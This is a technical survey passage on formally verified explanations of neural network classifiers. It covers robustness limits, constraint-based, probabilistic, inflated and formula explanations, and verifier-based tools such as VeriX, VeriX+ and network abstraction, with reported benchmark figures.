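Izza and Marques-Silva criticize local robustness as a standard for judging models. They prove that no classifier with real-valued features is robust at every input, for any ε, unless it always predicts the same class. In their proof, the straight line between two inputs with different classes must contain a point where the class changes. Inputs of both classes lie arbitrarily close to that point, so the classifier is not robust there, however small ε is.

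The paper's smallest example is a linear classifier with one feature, trained on the five values 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Its predicted class changes at about 0.6946. The nearest training value is 0.7, so a test on the training data would find the model robust for any ε below about 0.0054, even though it is not robust for any positive ε at the point where the class changes.

Izza and Marques-Silva also searched 13 binarized neural networks, whose restricted arithmetic makes exact reasoning easier, for two inputs that differ by the smallest possible step but are classified differently. The networks classified handwritten digits or small color photos. The solver found such a pair in every network, each within 158 seconds. They conclude that testing robustness at sampled inputs is misguided, because every model that passes such a test fails at some other input.

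This is a fair objection to calling a whole model robust after testing a sample, but it is less convincing against the individual tests. The proof at 0.7 holds for that input, and any classifier that separates two classes must have a boundary. The practical question is how often real inputs fall near it. The search does not measure this, because it could pick any two inputs in the feature space.

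The objection does not refute robust explanations, because each one is about a single input. Izza and Marques-Silva themselves recommend robustness tools for computing explanations. But their result limits what a user can infer from a robust explanation. If an explanation of one image leaves out the background, the same network may still depend on the background in a similar image.

No ε is small enough to make every explanation empty, because inputs on the boundary have a non-empty explanation at every ε. With one ε for a whole dataset, an input far from the boundary may have an empty explanation, while one close to it may need every feature. The average explanation length hides this difference, so a study should also report how many explanations were empty and how many contained the whole input.

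### Choosing and reporting ε

Huang and Marques-Silva say that the choice depends on how many inputs the explanation should cover, or how much robustness the user wants. For measured quantities, the instrument's accuracy is a natural starting point. If a blood pressure reading can be off by 5 units, an explanation that holds only for changes of up to 1 unit does not cover the measurement error. Different features have different errors, so it makes sense to give each its own limit in its own units. This also removes the problem of scale, because the limit changes with the unit.

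A categorical feature, such as the color of a car, cannot change by 0.1. One can instead count how many features change, but then any ε below 1 allows no change, so the explanation is empty.

If the application doesn't suggest a limit on ε, a user can instead find the largest change that a given explanation withstands. A sufficient set stays sufficient when ε shrinks, so the user can run a binary search, testing the set at half the range, then at a quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten verifier queries locate the largest change to within about a thousandth of the range, if the verifier can answer them all.

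In the three-feature model, {a} is sufficient for any ε below 0.167 and {b, c} only for ε below 0.125, which gives the user a reason to prefer {a} that the lists of features alone don't provide. The same search on the empty set shows that no prediction changes for any ε below 0.071. One more query, with the free features unrestricted, checks whether an explanation is sufficient without any limit on ε. {a} fails this check, but the explanation in Izza and Marques-Silva's two-feature example would pass, so reporting it only for ε = 0.7 would understate what the verifier could prove.

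An explainer can also give explanations at several values of ε, as the VeriX map does. Separate runs of the deletion algorithm can return unrelated sets, such as {a} at ε = 0.15 and {b, c} at ε = 0.12, which makes the series hard to read. An explainer can avoid this by starting with the largest ε and keeping every freed feature free as ε shrinks. In the three-feature model, this gives {a, b, c} at 0.5, {a, b} at 0.25, {a} at 0.15 and the empty set at 0.05. It also saves queries, because features already free need no further test. The largest values of ε still take the most computation, and on a big network the verifier may finish only for the smaller ones.

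Wu and colleagues let the user pick a value of ε from the map to suit the application. Users may pick the value whose explanation looks most sensible. On the handwritten 0, some values bring out the shape of the digit better than others, and a viewer who sees only the best one may think that the network recognizes digits the way people do. Setting ε before computing any explanations, or publishing the whole series of explanations, makes this selection harder.

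## What other remedies are there for long explanations?

Limiting how far features can change is only one way to deal with a long explanation. An explainer can also ignore inputs that cannot occur, accept a small share of exceptions, or replace exact values with ranges. Developers can also train a network so that a few features are enough. (A better traversal order helps too, but only if a shorter explanation exists.)

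### Ruling out impossible inputs

A constraint C describes which inputs can occur. With a constraint, a set X is sufficient if

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[C(\mathbf{x}) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c\big),$$

so an input that violates C no longer counts as a counterexample.

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* gives the example of a company that uses a model to choose which graduates to interview, based on whether they took courses in logic, probability, artificial intelligence (AI) and knowledge representation. The model picks a student who took only probability and AI. Without constraints, the only explanation has three features: the student took probability, took AI and did not take logic. But the school requires probability for anyone who takes AI, so the explanation can leave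 out probability and keep only the other two features.

The same paper proves that every ordinary explanation contains one that is sufficient under the constraints. If one feature's value determines all the others, an explanation with n features can shrink to a single feature. However, the deletion algorithm may free different features once the constraints apply, and end with a longer set than before. To avoid this, an explainer can start from the ordinary explanation and try to drop more features.

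The constraints can come from an expert or from data. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* treats each feature in turn as the class to predict and uses a solver to find short if-then rules that hold in every row of the data. In its example from census data, a model predicts a high income for a married salesman, and the explanation lists education, marital status, occupation and family relationship. The rule "if husband, then married" makes marital status redundant, which leaves three features.

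A rule can hold in every row of a dataset and still be false. In the paper's six-row sample of the census data, both people with professional jobs are women, so "if professional, then female" would pass as a rule. An explainer that used this rule would never test the model on a male professional, and could leave sex out of an explanation even if the model treats men and women differently. The method therefore reports which rules each explanation used, so a person can check them.

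Even a true constraint can produce a misleading explanation. Suppose again that columns x and y are always equal, but the model reads only x. Then {y} is still a minimal explanation. Cooper and Amgoud call explanations like this superfluous. They filter explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs an explanation applies to, keeping one only if no other explanation covers all of its inputs and more.

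In one of their examples, the model reads only one feature, which is 1 exactly when at least half of the other features are 1. With 20 features that all equal 1, there are 92,378 explanations that omit the feature the model reads, and the filter removes all of them. But it cannot choose between {x} and {y} in the two-column case, because they cover the same inputs.

Adding constraints to an ordinary query is simple, since the solver takes them as input along with the network. The coverage filter requires much more computation. Cooper and Amgoud prove that checking whether a sufficient set passes the filter is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

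They also consider counting only the rows of a dataset as possible inputs. Checking whether a set of features is an explanation then takes one pass over the rows and works for any model. But the explanation is guaranteed to hold only for those rows. If the data contain no platypus, "milks its young" can explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "lays eggs" can explain why an eagle is not. A platypus does both, so the two explanations contradict each other.

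### Allowing some exceptions

With a *probabilistic abductive explanation*, as with an anchor, the prediction must hold with at least a chosen probability τ when the free features vary at random according to a distribution D. Here, though, the explainer computes the probability exactly.

The effect depends heavily on D. In the 784-pixel model, where every pixel is 1 and has a weight of 0.05, only 39 pixels can be free under a full guarantee with a margin of 2. If the free pixels take independent, uniformly random values, about 71 can be free at a 95% threshold, so the explanation falls from 745 pixels to 713. Now suppose, for the same model and image, that each free pixel stays at 1 with probability 97% and otherwise drops to 0. Even with all 784 pixels free, the probability that fewer than 40 drop to 0 is more than 99%, so the explanation is empty.

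Allowing exceptions also makes minimal sets harder to find, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. For example, suppose the score is 4a + 2b + c − 2.5 and free features vary uniformly between 0 and 1. At the input (0, 1, 1), the class is "yes" with a margin of 0.5.

| Fixed | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| none | 75% |
| a | 6% |
| b | 97% |
| c | 86% |
| a, b | 50% |
| a, c | 25% |
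| b, c | 100% |
| a, b, c | 100% |

At a 95% threshold, {b} qualifies but {a, b} does not, because a has its worst possible value here. The deletion algorithm can therefore return an explanation that is not minimal. If it tries to free c, b and a in that order, it cannot free c or b while a is fixed. It then frees a and stops at {b, c}, although {b} alone qualifies.

A second pass would drop c, but repeated passes don't always work. Suppose two features each take one of ten equally likely values, 0 to 9, and the class is "yes" unless exactly one of them is 0. At (0, 0), the probability of "yes" is 100% with both features fixed, 10% with one fixed and 82% with neither fixed. At an 80% threshold, neither feature can be dropped alone, even though the empty set qualifies.

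In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), Izza, Huang and colleagues call a set of features locally minimal if dropping any one of them breaks the condition. They show how to compute such sets in polynomial time for decision trees. In their tests on decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and decision graphs, most locally minimal sets contained no smaller set that met the condition. They did not test neural networks.

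Neural networks are much harder because the explainer has to measure how often the prediction holds, and one counterexample no longer settles the question. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a minimum probabilistic explanation of a ReLU network is hard for NP^PP, a class of problems that combine an NP-style search with a form of counting. In practice, users of large networks estimate that frequency by sampling.

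### Ranges instead of exact values

The remedies so far remove features from the list. An *inflated explanation*, like the earlier rule about drivers and the colors of their cars, keeps the same features but replaces each fixed value vᵢ with a set of safe values Eᵢ:

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i \in E_i)\Big] \rightarrow \big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c\big).$$

No Eᵢ can grow any further without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee is as strict as before and covers more inputs.

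Izza and colleagues also give the example of a student with a grade of B. The grade depends on either a weighted sum of quiz, exam and homework marks or the mark for an optional project, whichever is larger. An ordinary explanation is "quiz = 5 and project = 8". The inflated version is "quiz between 0 and 6.6, and project between 7 and 8.8", which gives the student much more information about what would change the grade.

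To compute the ranges, the explainer starts from an abductive explanation and widens one feature at a time, with a solver query at each step. The features it widens first can use up the whole margin. In the three-feature model with the score 4a + 2b + c − 6.5, the explanation at (1, 1, 1) contains all three features and the margin is 0.5. If the explainer widens a first, a can fall almost to 0.875, which leaves b and c hardly any room to fall. If all three features fall by the same amount, each can fall by about 0.07.

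Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests with 100 trees. The number of inputs covered grew by a factor of 5 on one dataset and by 5 × 10³⁸ on another. The factors can be this large because the gains multiply across features. If each of 20 features can take ten times as many values, the coverage grows by a factor of 10²⁰. The lists were no shorter, with about 23 of 40 features on the dataset with the largest gain. Inflating an explanation took less than 30 seconds on average for every dataset except one, where it took 144 seconds.

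### Fixed tolerances and groups

Choosing the ranges in advance is faster. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an anonymous draft, lets every feature in the explanation vary by up to δ, while the free features can take any value. The deletion algorithm then works as usual. A robust minimal explanation instead limits how far the free features can vary and holds the features in the explanation at their exact values.

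This tolerance can make an explanation longer. In the three-feature model with threshold 2.5, {a} is sufficient at (1, 1, 1). With δ = 0.4, a can fall to 0.6, and the lowest possible score for {a} is −0.1. Adding b raises the lowest score to 1.1, so {a, b} is minimal. However, {a, b} is not an abductive explanation, because {a} alone is sufficient when a is exactly 1. This contradicts the draft's statement that its explanations are always abductive explanations as well.

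The draft's tests used five tabular datasets and ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 10 units. Depending on the dataset, the explanations covered up to 20–50% of the volume of inflated explanations. Each took one or two seconds to compute, compared with 5 to 35 seconds for an inflated explanation. But for some inputs, no explanation exists, because the class can change even if every feature stays within δ. At δ = 0.09, only one of the five datasets had explanations for at least half of the tested inputs.

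The same method can produce one explanation for a group of inputs with the same class. It explains the group's average and gives each feature a tolerance proportional to how much that feature varies within the group. The resulting feature rankings agreed with the members' individual explanations better than those from SHAP, a popular heuristic that scores features by importance. However, the guarantee covers only inputs near the average. It did not hold for every member of the groups tested, because the members differed by more than the tolerances, so a group explanation is not a proof about each member.

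### Formulas that combine features

A separate range for each feature cannot express a trade-off, such as a high value of one feature making up for a low value of another. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) allows the explanation to be any formula over the input features that guarantees the class.

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, compare the options on a small ReLU network with three features between 0 and 4. For the input (1, 1, 3), they give three explanations:

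- The abductive explanation is x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3.
- An interval explanation is x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 3.
- A space explanation is x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4.

The abductive explanation covers a line, which has no volume. The interval explanation covers 19% of the feature space, and the space explanation covers 50%.

To find such a formula, the explainer makes a single solver query that combines the input's exact values, the network's constraints and the statement that the network predicts another class. These contradict each other, so the solver can produce a proof of the contradiction. *Craig interpolation* extracts from this proof a formula about the input features that is true of the actual input and still contradicts the combination of the network's constraints and the statement about another class. Every input that satisfies the formula therefore gets the same class.

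Labbaf and colleagues compared the three kinds of explanation on a network with 50 hidden units that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features. The results are averages per patient.

| Explanation | Features no longer fixed to one value | Equations and inequalities | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Space | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

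The drawback is that the explanations are hard to read, since few people can take in 51 inequalities about 13 features. For one variant of the method, removing every unnecessary inequality cut the average number from 51 to 3.8 but raised the time from 0.04 seconds to about 17. On a network for handwritten digits, most variants returned 209 inequalities and one returned more than 67,000. Simplifying these formulas exceeded the two-hour limit. The method handled larger images well, but its running time rose steeply as Labbaf and colleagues added hidden layers, probably because the solver was not designed for neural networks.

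Broadening a formula helps only up to a point. In the three-feature model, the broadest space explanation of a "yes" is 4a + 2b + c > 6.5, which is the model's own rule. For a large network, the broadest formula would be as hard to understand as the network.

### Training a network to need fewer features

All these methods explain a network that already exists. Bassan and colleagues instead train a network to produce an explanation with each prediction, a method they call sufficient subset training. The network has a second output that gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation.

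During training, each input goes through the network twice. On the second pass, the features in the explanation keep their values and the others change. Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}},$$

where the first term penalizes wrong predictions, the second penalizes predictions that change on the second pass, and the third penalizes large explanations. The weights λ and ξ set the balance between them.

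The other features can change in several ways. For images, Bassan and colleagues used the same attack as in their tests of Anchors and measured how often the prediction stayed the same on test images.

| Images | Explanation size | Predictions that survived | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15% |
| Small color photos (CIFAR-10) | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96% |
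| Photos (ImageNet) | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7% |

For digits, 1.42% is about 11 pixels. The network produces an explanation in a tiny fraction of a second because the explanation is part of its normal output.

The sufficiency of the sets has been tested but not proved, and on ImageNet the attack changed the prediction for about one image in five. The sets are also not guaranteed to be minimal.

The small sets may also provide little information about which pixels matter. As Bassan and colleagues note, this training is similar to adversarial training, so it may make the network less sensitive to small changes in any pixel. If the attack could change every pixel without changing the prediction, even the empty set would pass the test. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the pixels outside the explanation with zeros and made the penalty on size almost zero. The explanations then contained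 about half of the pixels, which they attribute to random initialization.

For text, Bassan and colleagues trained versions of the language model BERT. On movie reviews, the explanations contained 29% of the text when a mask symbol replaced the other words, and 50% when random words did. The predictions stayed the same 98% and 96% of the time, respectively, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Random words are a harder test because some of them suggest the opposite class.

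This kind of training takes at least twice the usual computation and cannot explain a network already in use. But its output could be a good starting point for a proof. A verifier could check each proposed set with one query and, if the check failed, add features until the set was sufficient.

### Which remedies keep the guarantee?

Explanations that use constraints or ranges are still proven to hold without exception, although a proof that uses constraints depends on those constraints being correct. Probabilistic explanations are not certain to hold, and trained explanations have no proof at all.

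| Remedy | Inputs covered by a proof | Effect on the list of features | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | all that satisfy the constraints | can shorten it | rule lists, boosted trees, binarized neural networks |
| Probabilistic | a share of them, under a chosen distribution | can shorten it | decision trees, naive Bayes, decision graphs |
| Inflated | all within the ranges | none | random forests, small ReLU networks |
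| Fixed tolerance | all within the tolerance | can lengthen it | small ReLU networks |
| Space | all that satisfy the formula | replaces it with a formula | ReLU networks with up to four hidden layers |
| Training | none | usually short for images, longer for text | image networks with up to 50 layers, BERT |

Researchers have therefore run only one remedy in the table on large modern networks, and it comes without a proof. Additive networks, which process each feature separately and add up the results, are easier to explain exactly, but they too have to be chosen before training.

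## How was exact verification extended to larger networks?

Exact explanations became feasible for larger networks when explainers began using verifiers built for neural networks. Limiting how far the free features can move made this straightforward, because each query then becomes an ordinary robustness query, the kind these verifiers were designed to handle.

A robustness query asks whether any input within a distance ε of the input v gets a different class. To turn it into a query about an explanation, the explainer only has to adjust the range of each feature. When every feature has its own limit, a free feature ranges from vᵢ − ε to vᵢ + ε, or to the edge of its domain if that is closer, and a fixed feature keeps the single value vᵢ. Take the three-feature model with the score 4a + 2b + c − 6.5, the input (1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1. To check {a}, the explainer asks for a counterexample within

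$$a = 1,\quad 0.9 \leq b \leq 1,\quad 0.9 \leq c \leq 1.$$

The lowest score in this box is 4 + 1.8 + 0.9 − 6.5 = 0.2, so there is none, and {a} is sufficient.

La Malfa and colleagues had already used verifiers this way for text in 2021. Two years later, Huang and Marques-Silva stated the general result that any robustness tool can compute explanations if it meets three conditions. It must let the user fix features. It must report only real counterexamples, because a false one would make the explainer keep a feature it could have freed. It must also find a counterexample whenever one exists, because otherwise an insufficient set could pass the check. The explainer no longer needs its own logical encoding of the model, so the result also covers models that had no such encoding, such as support vector machines.

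Earlier explainers had only handled networks with up to a few tens of ReLUs. Huang and Marques-Silva explained 45 aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, spread over six hidden layers. They ran the deletion algorithm with the verifier Marabou and allowed up to 4,800 seconds for each query. But these networks have only five input features, so each explanation took five queries. The tests show that a verifier can settle much harder queries than the 2018 solvers were given, but not whether it is practical to run the hundreds of queries that an image requires.

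### One pixel at a time

VeriX, which Wu and colleagues released as a preprint in 2022 and presented at NeurIPS in 2023, deals with those hundreds of queries. It also uses Marabou to run the deletion algorithm over the pixels of an image, and lets the free pixels change by up to ε. Whenever a counterexample forces it to keep a pixel, it stores the counterexample with that pixel.

The stored counterexample always changes the kept pixel, because changing only the pixels freed earlier cannot flip the prediction. It therefore shows one way the pixel matters, and obtaining it requires no extra computation. For a handwritten 1, Wu and colleagues colored the kept pixels by the class of their counterexamples, which was 8, 5 or 2. Many of these pixels lie in the black background and must stay dark for the network to rule out the other digits. However, each counterexample depends on which pixels VeriX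 had already freed, so a different traversal order could pair the same pixel with a different digit.

VeriX chooses the traversal order with a quick test. It changes one pixel at a time, runs the network, and records how much the confidence in the predicted class c falls:

$$\text{sensitivity}(i) = f_c(\mathbf{v}) - f_c(\mathbf{v}^{(i)}),$$

where v⁽ⁱ⁾ is the image with only pixel i replaced. For traffic signs, the replacement value is 0. For digits, VeriX reverses the brightness instead, because most background pixels are already 0 and setting them to 0 would change nothing. It then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. In the three-feature model this gives the order c, b, a, which finds the minimum explanation {a}.

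Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of color photos of road signs. The table gives averages per image, with the same limits as before (5% for digits and 0.5% for signs).

| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, sensitivity order | 180.6 | 174.8 | 357.0 | 853.9 |
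| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157.5 | 383.5 | 814.2 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.5 | 557.7 | 26.2 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9.0 | 452.9 | 7.9 |

On digits, the sensitivity order made explanations 39% smaller than a random order did. It also took slightly longer, probably because queries get harder as more pixels become free. On signs, the explanations were only 7% smaller. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) compared orders on a different digit classifier. Their explanations averaged 153 pixels with the sensitivity order, 176 when they ranked pixels by SHAP scores, and 231 when they went through the pixels in sequence.

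Anchors and LIME were far faster but gave larger explanations, partly because Anchors selects whole segments of an image. If a bright patch in the background disrupts the segmentation, the anchor can include an area outside the sign. Wu and colleagues also tested the anchors by pasting each one onto 1,000 other images from the same dataset. The predicted class stayed the same every time for 37 of 100 digit anchors and 15 of 100 sign anchors. In one case, the network classified a "keep right" anchor on a new background as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence.

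The paper lists VeriX at 100% in the same columns, but that figure comes from a proof about changes of up to ε, and a new background changes pixels by much more than 5%. The paper does not report how VeriX explanations performed on the pasted backgrounds. The comparison does show that these anchors often failed a test close to the one the Anchors paper used to justify them.

### Estimating a position on the taxiway

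The aircraft taxiing network outputs a distance, not a class, so "the same prediction" needs a new meaning. VeriX requires the estimate to stay within a tolerance δ of the original:

$$|f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{v})| \leq \delta.$$

The network takes a 27-by-54-pixel grayscale image cropped to show the taxiway. The explanations kept the more distant line and the area around the taxiway's centerline. They also kept pixels at the bottom middle of some images where no line was visible. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has to check whether the centerline is present, much as a digit classifier checks that the background is black.

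The demonstration is appealing but provides little evidence about safety. The six images shown have errors of at most 0.2 meters, while the network's average error on test data was 0.824 meters, so they are more favorable than a typical case. The account of the test also omits the value of δ, so readers can't tell whether the proof rules out a drift of ten centimeters or of two meters.

### How large were these networks?

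Both networks were small for the size of their inputs. The digit classifier had two hidden layers with 10 ReLUs each. The traffic sign classifier began with two convolutions, but the paper lists no ReLUs for them, only 20 in the next layer. Each network therefore had 20 ReLUs, the same number as the larger digit networks that Ignatiev and colleagues explained in 2018.

VeriX took 175 seconds per digit image, against about 53 for the 2018 explainer. But VeriX had to rule out up to nine rival digits in each query, while the earlier networks only had to tell two digits apart. The progress was in handling larger tasks, with ten classes instead of two, color photos, and a network that estimates a quantity.

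Wu and colleagues also measured how the time per explanation, in seconds, grows with the network. Here they set ε to 3% everywhere.

| Network | ReLUs | Digits | Taxiway | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 20 | 161 | 115 | 675 |
| Larger fully connected | 60 | 616 | 387 | 1,830 |
| Convolutional | 20 | 4,957 | 8,815 | 12,935 |

Tripling the number of ReLUs made an explanation take roughly three to four times as long. The convolutional network was much slower, at about three and a half hours per traffic sign, although it has no more ReLUs than the smallest network. So the number of ReLUs is at best a rough guide to how long an explanation takes.

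On the two fully connected networks, the taxiway images were quicker to explain than the digits, even though they have almost twice as many pixels. The taxiway network outputs a single number, so the verifier has no other classes to rule out.

### Checking pixels in batches

In 2024, Wu and colleagues released VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations and runs faster. It saves most of the time by freeing many pixels with one query. VeriX+ splits the ordered list of pixels in half and checks whether the whole first half can be free. If so, it moves on to the second half; otherwise, it splits the first half again and repeats the check. For an image with 1,024 pixels where only the last one in the order has to stay fixed, checking the pixels one by one takes 1,024 queries, while this binary search takes 20.

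The result is the same explanation VeriX would find with that order, because if all the pixels in a batch can be free together, each would also have passed the check individually.

Testing pixels in batches no longer reduces the number of queries when explanations are long. If every pixel has to stay, every batch fails and the search ends up testing each pixel individually. By the paper's formula, an image with n pixels then needs up to 2n − 1 queries, or 1,567 for a digit image, about twice as many as the simple loop. A whole-input explanation therefore takes this method more queries than any other result. Huang and Marques-Silva's initial tests on their five-feature networks similarly suggested that a batch method would need more queries than the simple loop.

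VeriX+ also saves time within each query. To show that an image is still classified as a 3, the verifier has to compare the score for 3 with the scores of the nine other digits. VeriX+ starts with the other digit that scores highest on the original image, because it is the most likely to overtake 3, and stops as soon as it finds a counterexample.

VeriX+ changes the traversal order to make the explanations smaller. The old sensitivity test sets a pixel to 0 or reverses it, and the effect of such a large change can poorly predict the effect of a 1% change. VeriX+ lets each pixel vary by ε on its own and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's score. It tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first, because varying them does the least harm to that score. It uses fast approximate bounds for this step, but a loose bound can only make the order worse, since Marabou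 still decides every query.

The next table compares VeriX with all these changes combined. It covers the first 100 test images of each dataset, except those whose explanation was empty. Free pixels could change by 5% for digits and by 1% for signs and the small color photos of CIFAR-10.

| Network | Pixels, VeriX | Pixels, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX | Seconds, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7 | 179.5 | 92.3 | 28.4 |
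| Digits, convolutional | 105.7 | 100.8 | 439.2 | 42.0 |
| Signs, fully connected | 529.4 | 333.6 | 614.9 | 149.7 |
| Signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 355.8 | 1,897.6 | 251.0 |
| Photos, fully connected | 588.9 | 465.8 | 438.0 | 238.8 |
| Photos, convolutional | 664.8 | 553.5 | 1,617.0 | 371.1 |

The two gains the paper highlights come from different networks. Explanations had 38% fewer pixels on the convolutional network for signs and took 90% less time to produce on the convolutional network for digits, where they shrank by only 5%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the digit explanations were already close to the minimum size.

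The binary search helped most where explanations were short, as expected from the query counts. By itself, it made the explainer about 8.6 times faster on the convolutional network for digits, which had the shortest explanations, but only 1.2 times faster on the fully connected network for photos, where more than half of the pixels had to stay in the explanation.

VeriX+ can also replace the binary search with QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for finding the conflicting constraints in an unsolvable problem. Huang and Marques-Silva had proposed using it for models with many features but did not use it in their tests. When QuickXplain cannot free the first half of the pixels, it tries the second half before splitting either half. It can therefore free pixels in a different order than the binary search does and return a different explanation.

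With the old sensitivity order, using QuickXplain instead of binary search reduced the explanations for the fully connected sign network from 529 pixels to 485. With the new order, the sizes were almost the same, at 333.4 pixels with QuickXplain and 333.6 with binary search, but QuickXplain took about 30% longer. There seems to be little reason to use QuickXplain once the order is good, at least on these six networks.

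All six had 20 ReLUs, so VeriX+ made explanations cheaper without showing that the method works on a bigger network.

### Explaining a smaller network first

Batches reduce the number of queries, but each query still involves the full network. Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation for most queries by running them on a smaller network, called an abstract network. They build it so that any set of features sufficient for the abstract network is also sufficient for the original.

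To do this, they merge units that behave alike on the inputs under consideration. For example, many units with a sigmoid activation, a smooth function that levels off at 0 and 1, may give an output close to 1 for every allowed input. Merging loses information, so the abstract network f′ outputs a range of possible scores for each class, and this range always contains the original network's score. Suppose that the lowest possible score for the predicted class c is at least as high as the highest possible score for every rival j. Then for every allowed input x,

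$$f_c(\mathbf{x}) \geq \min f'_c(\mathbf{x}) \geq \max f'_j(\mathbf{x}) \geq f_j(\mathbf{x}),$$

so class c also wins in the original network.

The paper illustrates this with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 1, three hidden ReLUs and two classes. At the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network predicts class 2. The abstract network merges all three hidden units into one, while the refined network merges only the two with identical input weights.

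| Fixed features | Network | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Proves class 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | abstract | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| 3 | original | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |
| 3 | abstract | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| 3 | refined | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

The abstract network is enough to prove that features 2 and 3 are sufficient. It cannot prove that feature 3 is sufficient alone, because its two ranges overlap, even though the original network would pass. Splitting one unit back off removes the overlap. (Merging by adding up weights, as in this example, is safe here because all the weights are positive. The method in the paper deletes the merged units and adds the range of their possible contributions to the next layer, which is safe in general.)

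The full algorithm goes through the features one by one, like the deletion algorithm, and starts with an abstract network that has 10% of the original units. When a query fails, the explainer runs the possible counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature has to stay fixed. If it doesn't, the abstraction was too coarse, and the explainer tries again with an abstract network larger by 10% of the original units. Later queries tend to be harder, so they start from the size that last succeeded.

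With the same traversal order, this method produces the same explanation as the ordinary algorithm. Every intermediate set is already proven sufficient for the original network, so a user can stop early and still have that guarantee.

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on much larger networks than VeriX and VeriX+ had explained exactly. The digit classifier had seven hidden layers of 200 sigmoid units. The photo classifier was a convolutional ReLU network whose first fully connected layer takes 32,768 inputs. The sign classifier was a convolutional network with sigmoid units that distinguished all 43 types of sign, whereas the VeriX networks handled the ten most common. The tests also allowed smaller changes in brightness, 0.01 for digits and signs and 0.001 for photos, on a scale from 0 to 1.

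| | Digits | Photos | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, original network | 208 | 1,838 | 23,504 |
| Seconds, with abstraction | 122 | 1,181 | 10,235 |
| Time limit in a second test | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Pixels at the limit, original network | 408.7 | 448.7 | 502.4 |
| Pixels at the limit, with abstraction | 204.4 | 308.2 | 230.6 |

Abstraction cut the time by 41% for digits, 36% for photos and 56% for signs. The explanation sizes differ because both methods were stopped early. Given enough time, both would reach the same set. An appendix table gives 101.7 pixels instead of 230.6 for signs, probably a copying error, since 101.7 is the standard deviation of the ordinary method's sizes in the main table.

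Even with abstraction, explaining the classification of a traffic sign took nearly three hours. The explanations may also be larger than a strictly minimal one. The proof that the algorithm ends with a minimal set assumes that every query on the original network gets a definite answer, but the verifier, CORA, works with bounds on the network's outputs, which may not settle every query.

According to the paper, the benefits become much more pronounced in larger models with more nonlinear units. A test on a very small language network fits this, as abstraction only cut the time from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds. But on three photo classifiers of increasing size, it saved 29%, 25% and 29%, with no clear trend. The type of unit may matter more. When the digit and sign networks used ReLUs, the explanations at the time limit were only 14% and 17% smaller than with the ordinary method, but when they used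 sigmoids, the explanations were about half the size. The ReLU networks had shorter time limits, though, so the results are not directly comparable.

Bassan and colleagues also ran their method on the taxiway images, where it took 36 seconds per explanation. VeriX had taken 8,815 seconds per explanation with the same convolutional architecture. Abstraction saved about half the time in the controlled tests, so most of this 250-fold difference must have other causes. The verifiers were different, and probably the computers were too.

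Another test used the sign outlines included in the sign dataset. About 93% of the pixels in the verified explanations lay inside the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. This is some evidence that verified explanations pick out the object, although if a network relied on the background, its explanation should include background pixels.

### Reusing work between queries

VeriX treats every query as a new problem, even though consecutive queries differ in only a few pixels. Ignatiev and colleagues had avoided this in 2018. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) modified Marabou to reuse some of its work from one query in the next.

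Marabou searches for counterexamples by assuming that certain ReLUs are on or off and following the consequences. If it proves, for example, that no counterexample has the third ReLU on and the seventh off, that pair of assumptions is called a conflict. The conflict still holds if a later query covers a subset of the same inputs, because removing inputs cannot create a counterexample, so Marabou can skip that part of the search. If the later query covers new inputs, the conflict may no longer hold, and reusing it could lead to a false proof.

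Because of this restriction, the simple pixel loop can never reuse conflicts from one query in the next. After a success, the next query frees one more pixel, and after a failure, it frees another pixel in place of the failed one. Both changes bring in new inputs. Binary search can reuse conflicts when a batch fails, because the next query frees only half of that batch and so covers no new inputs.

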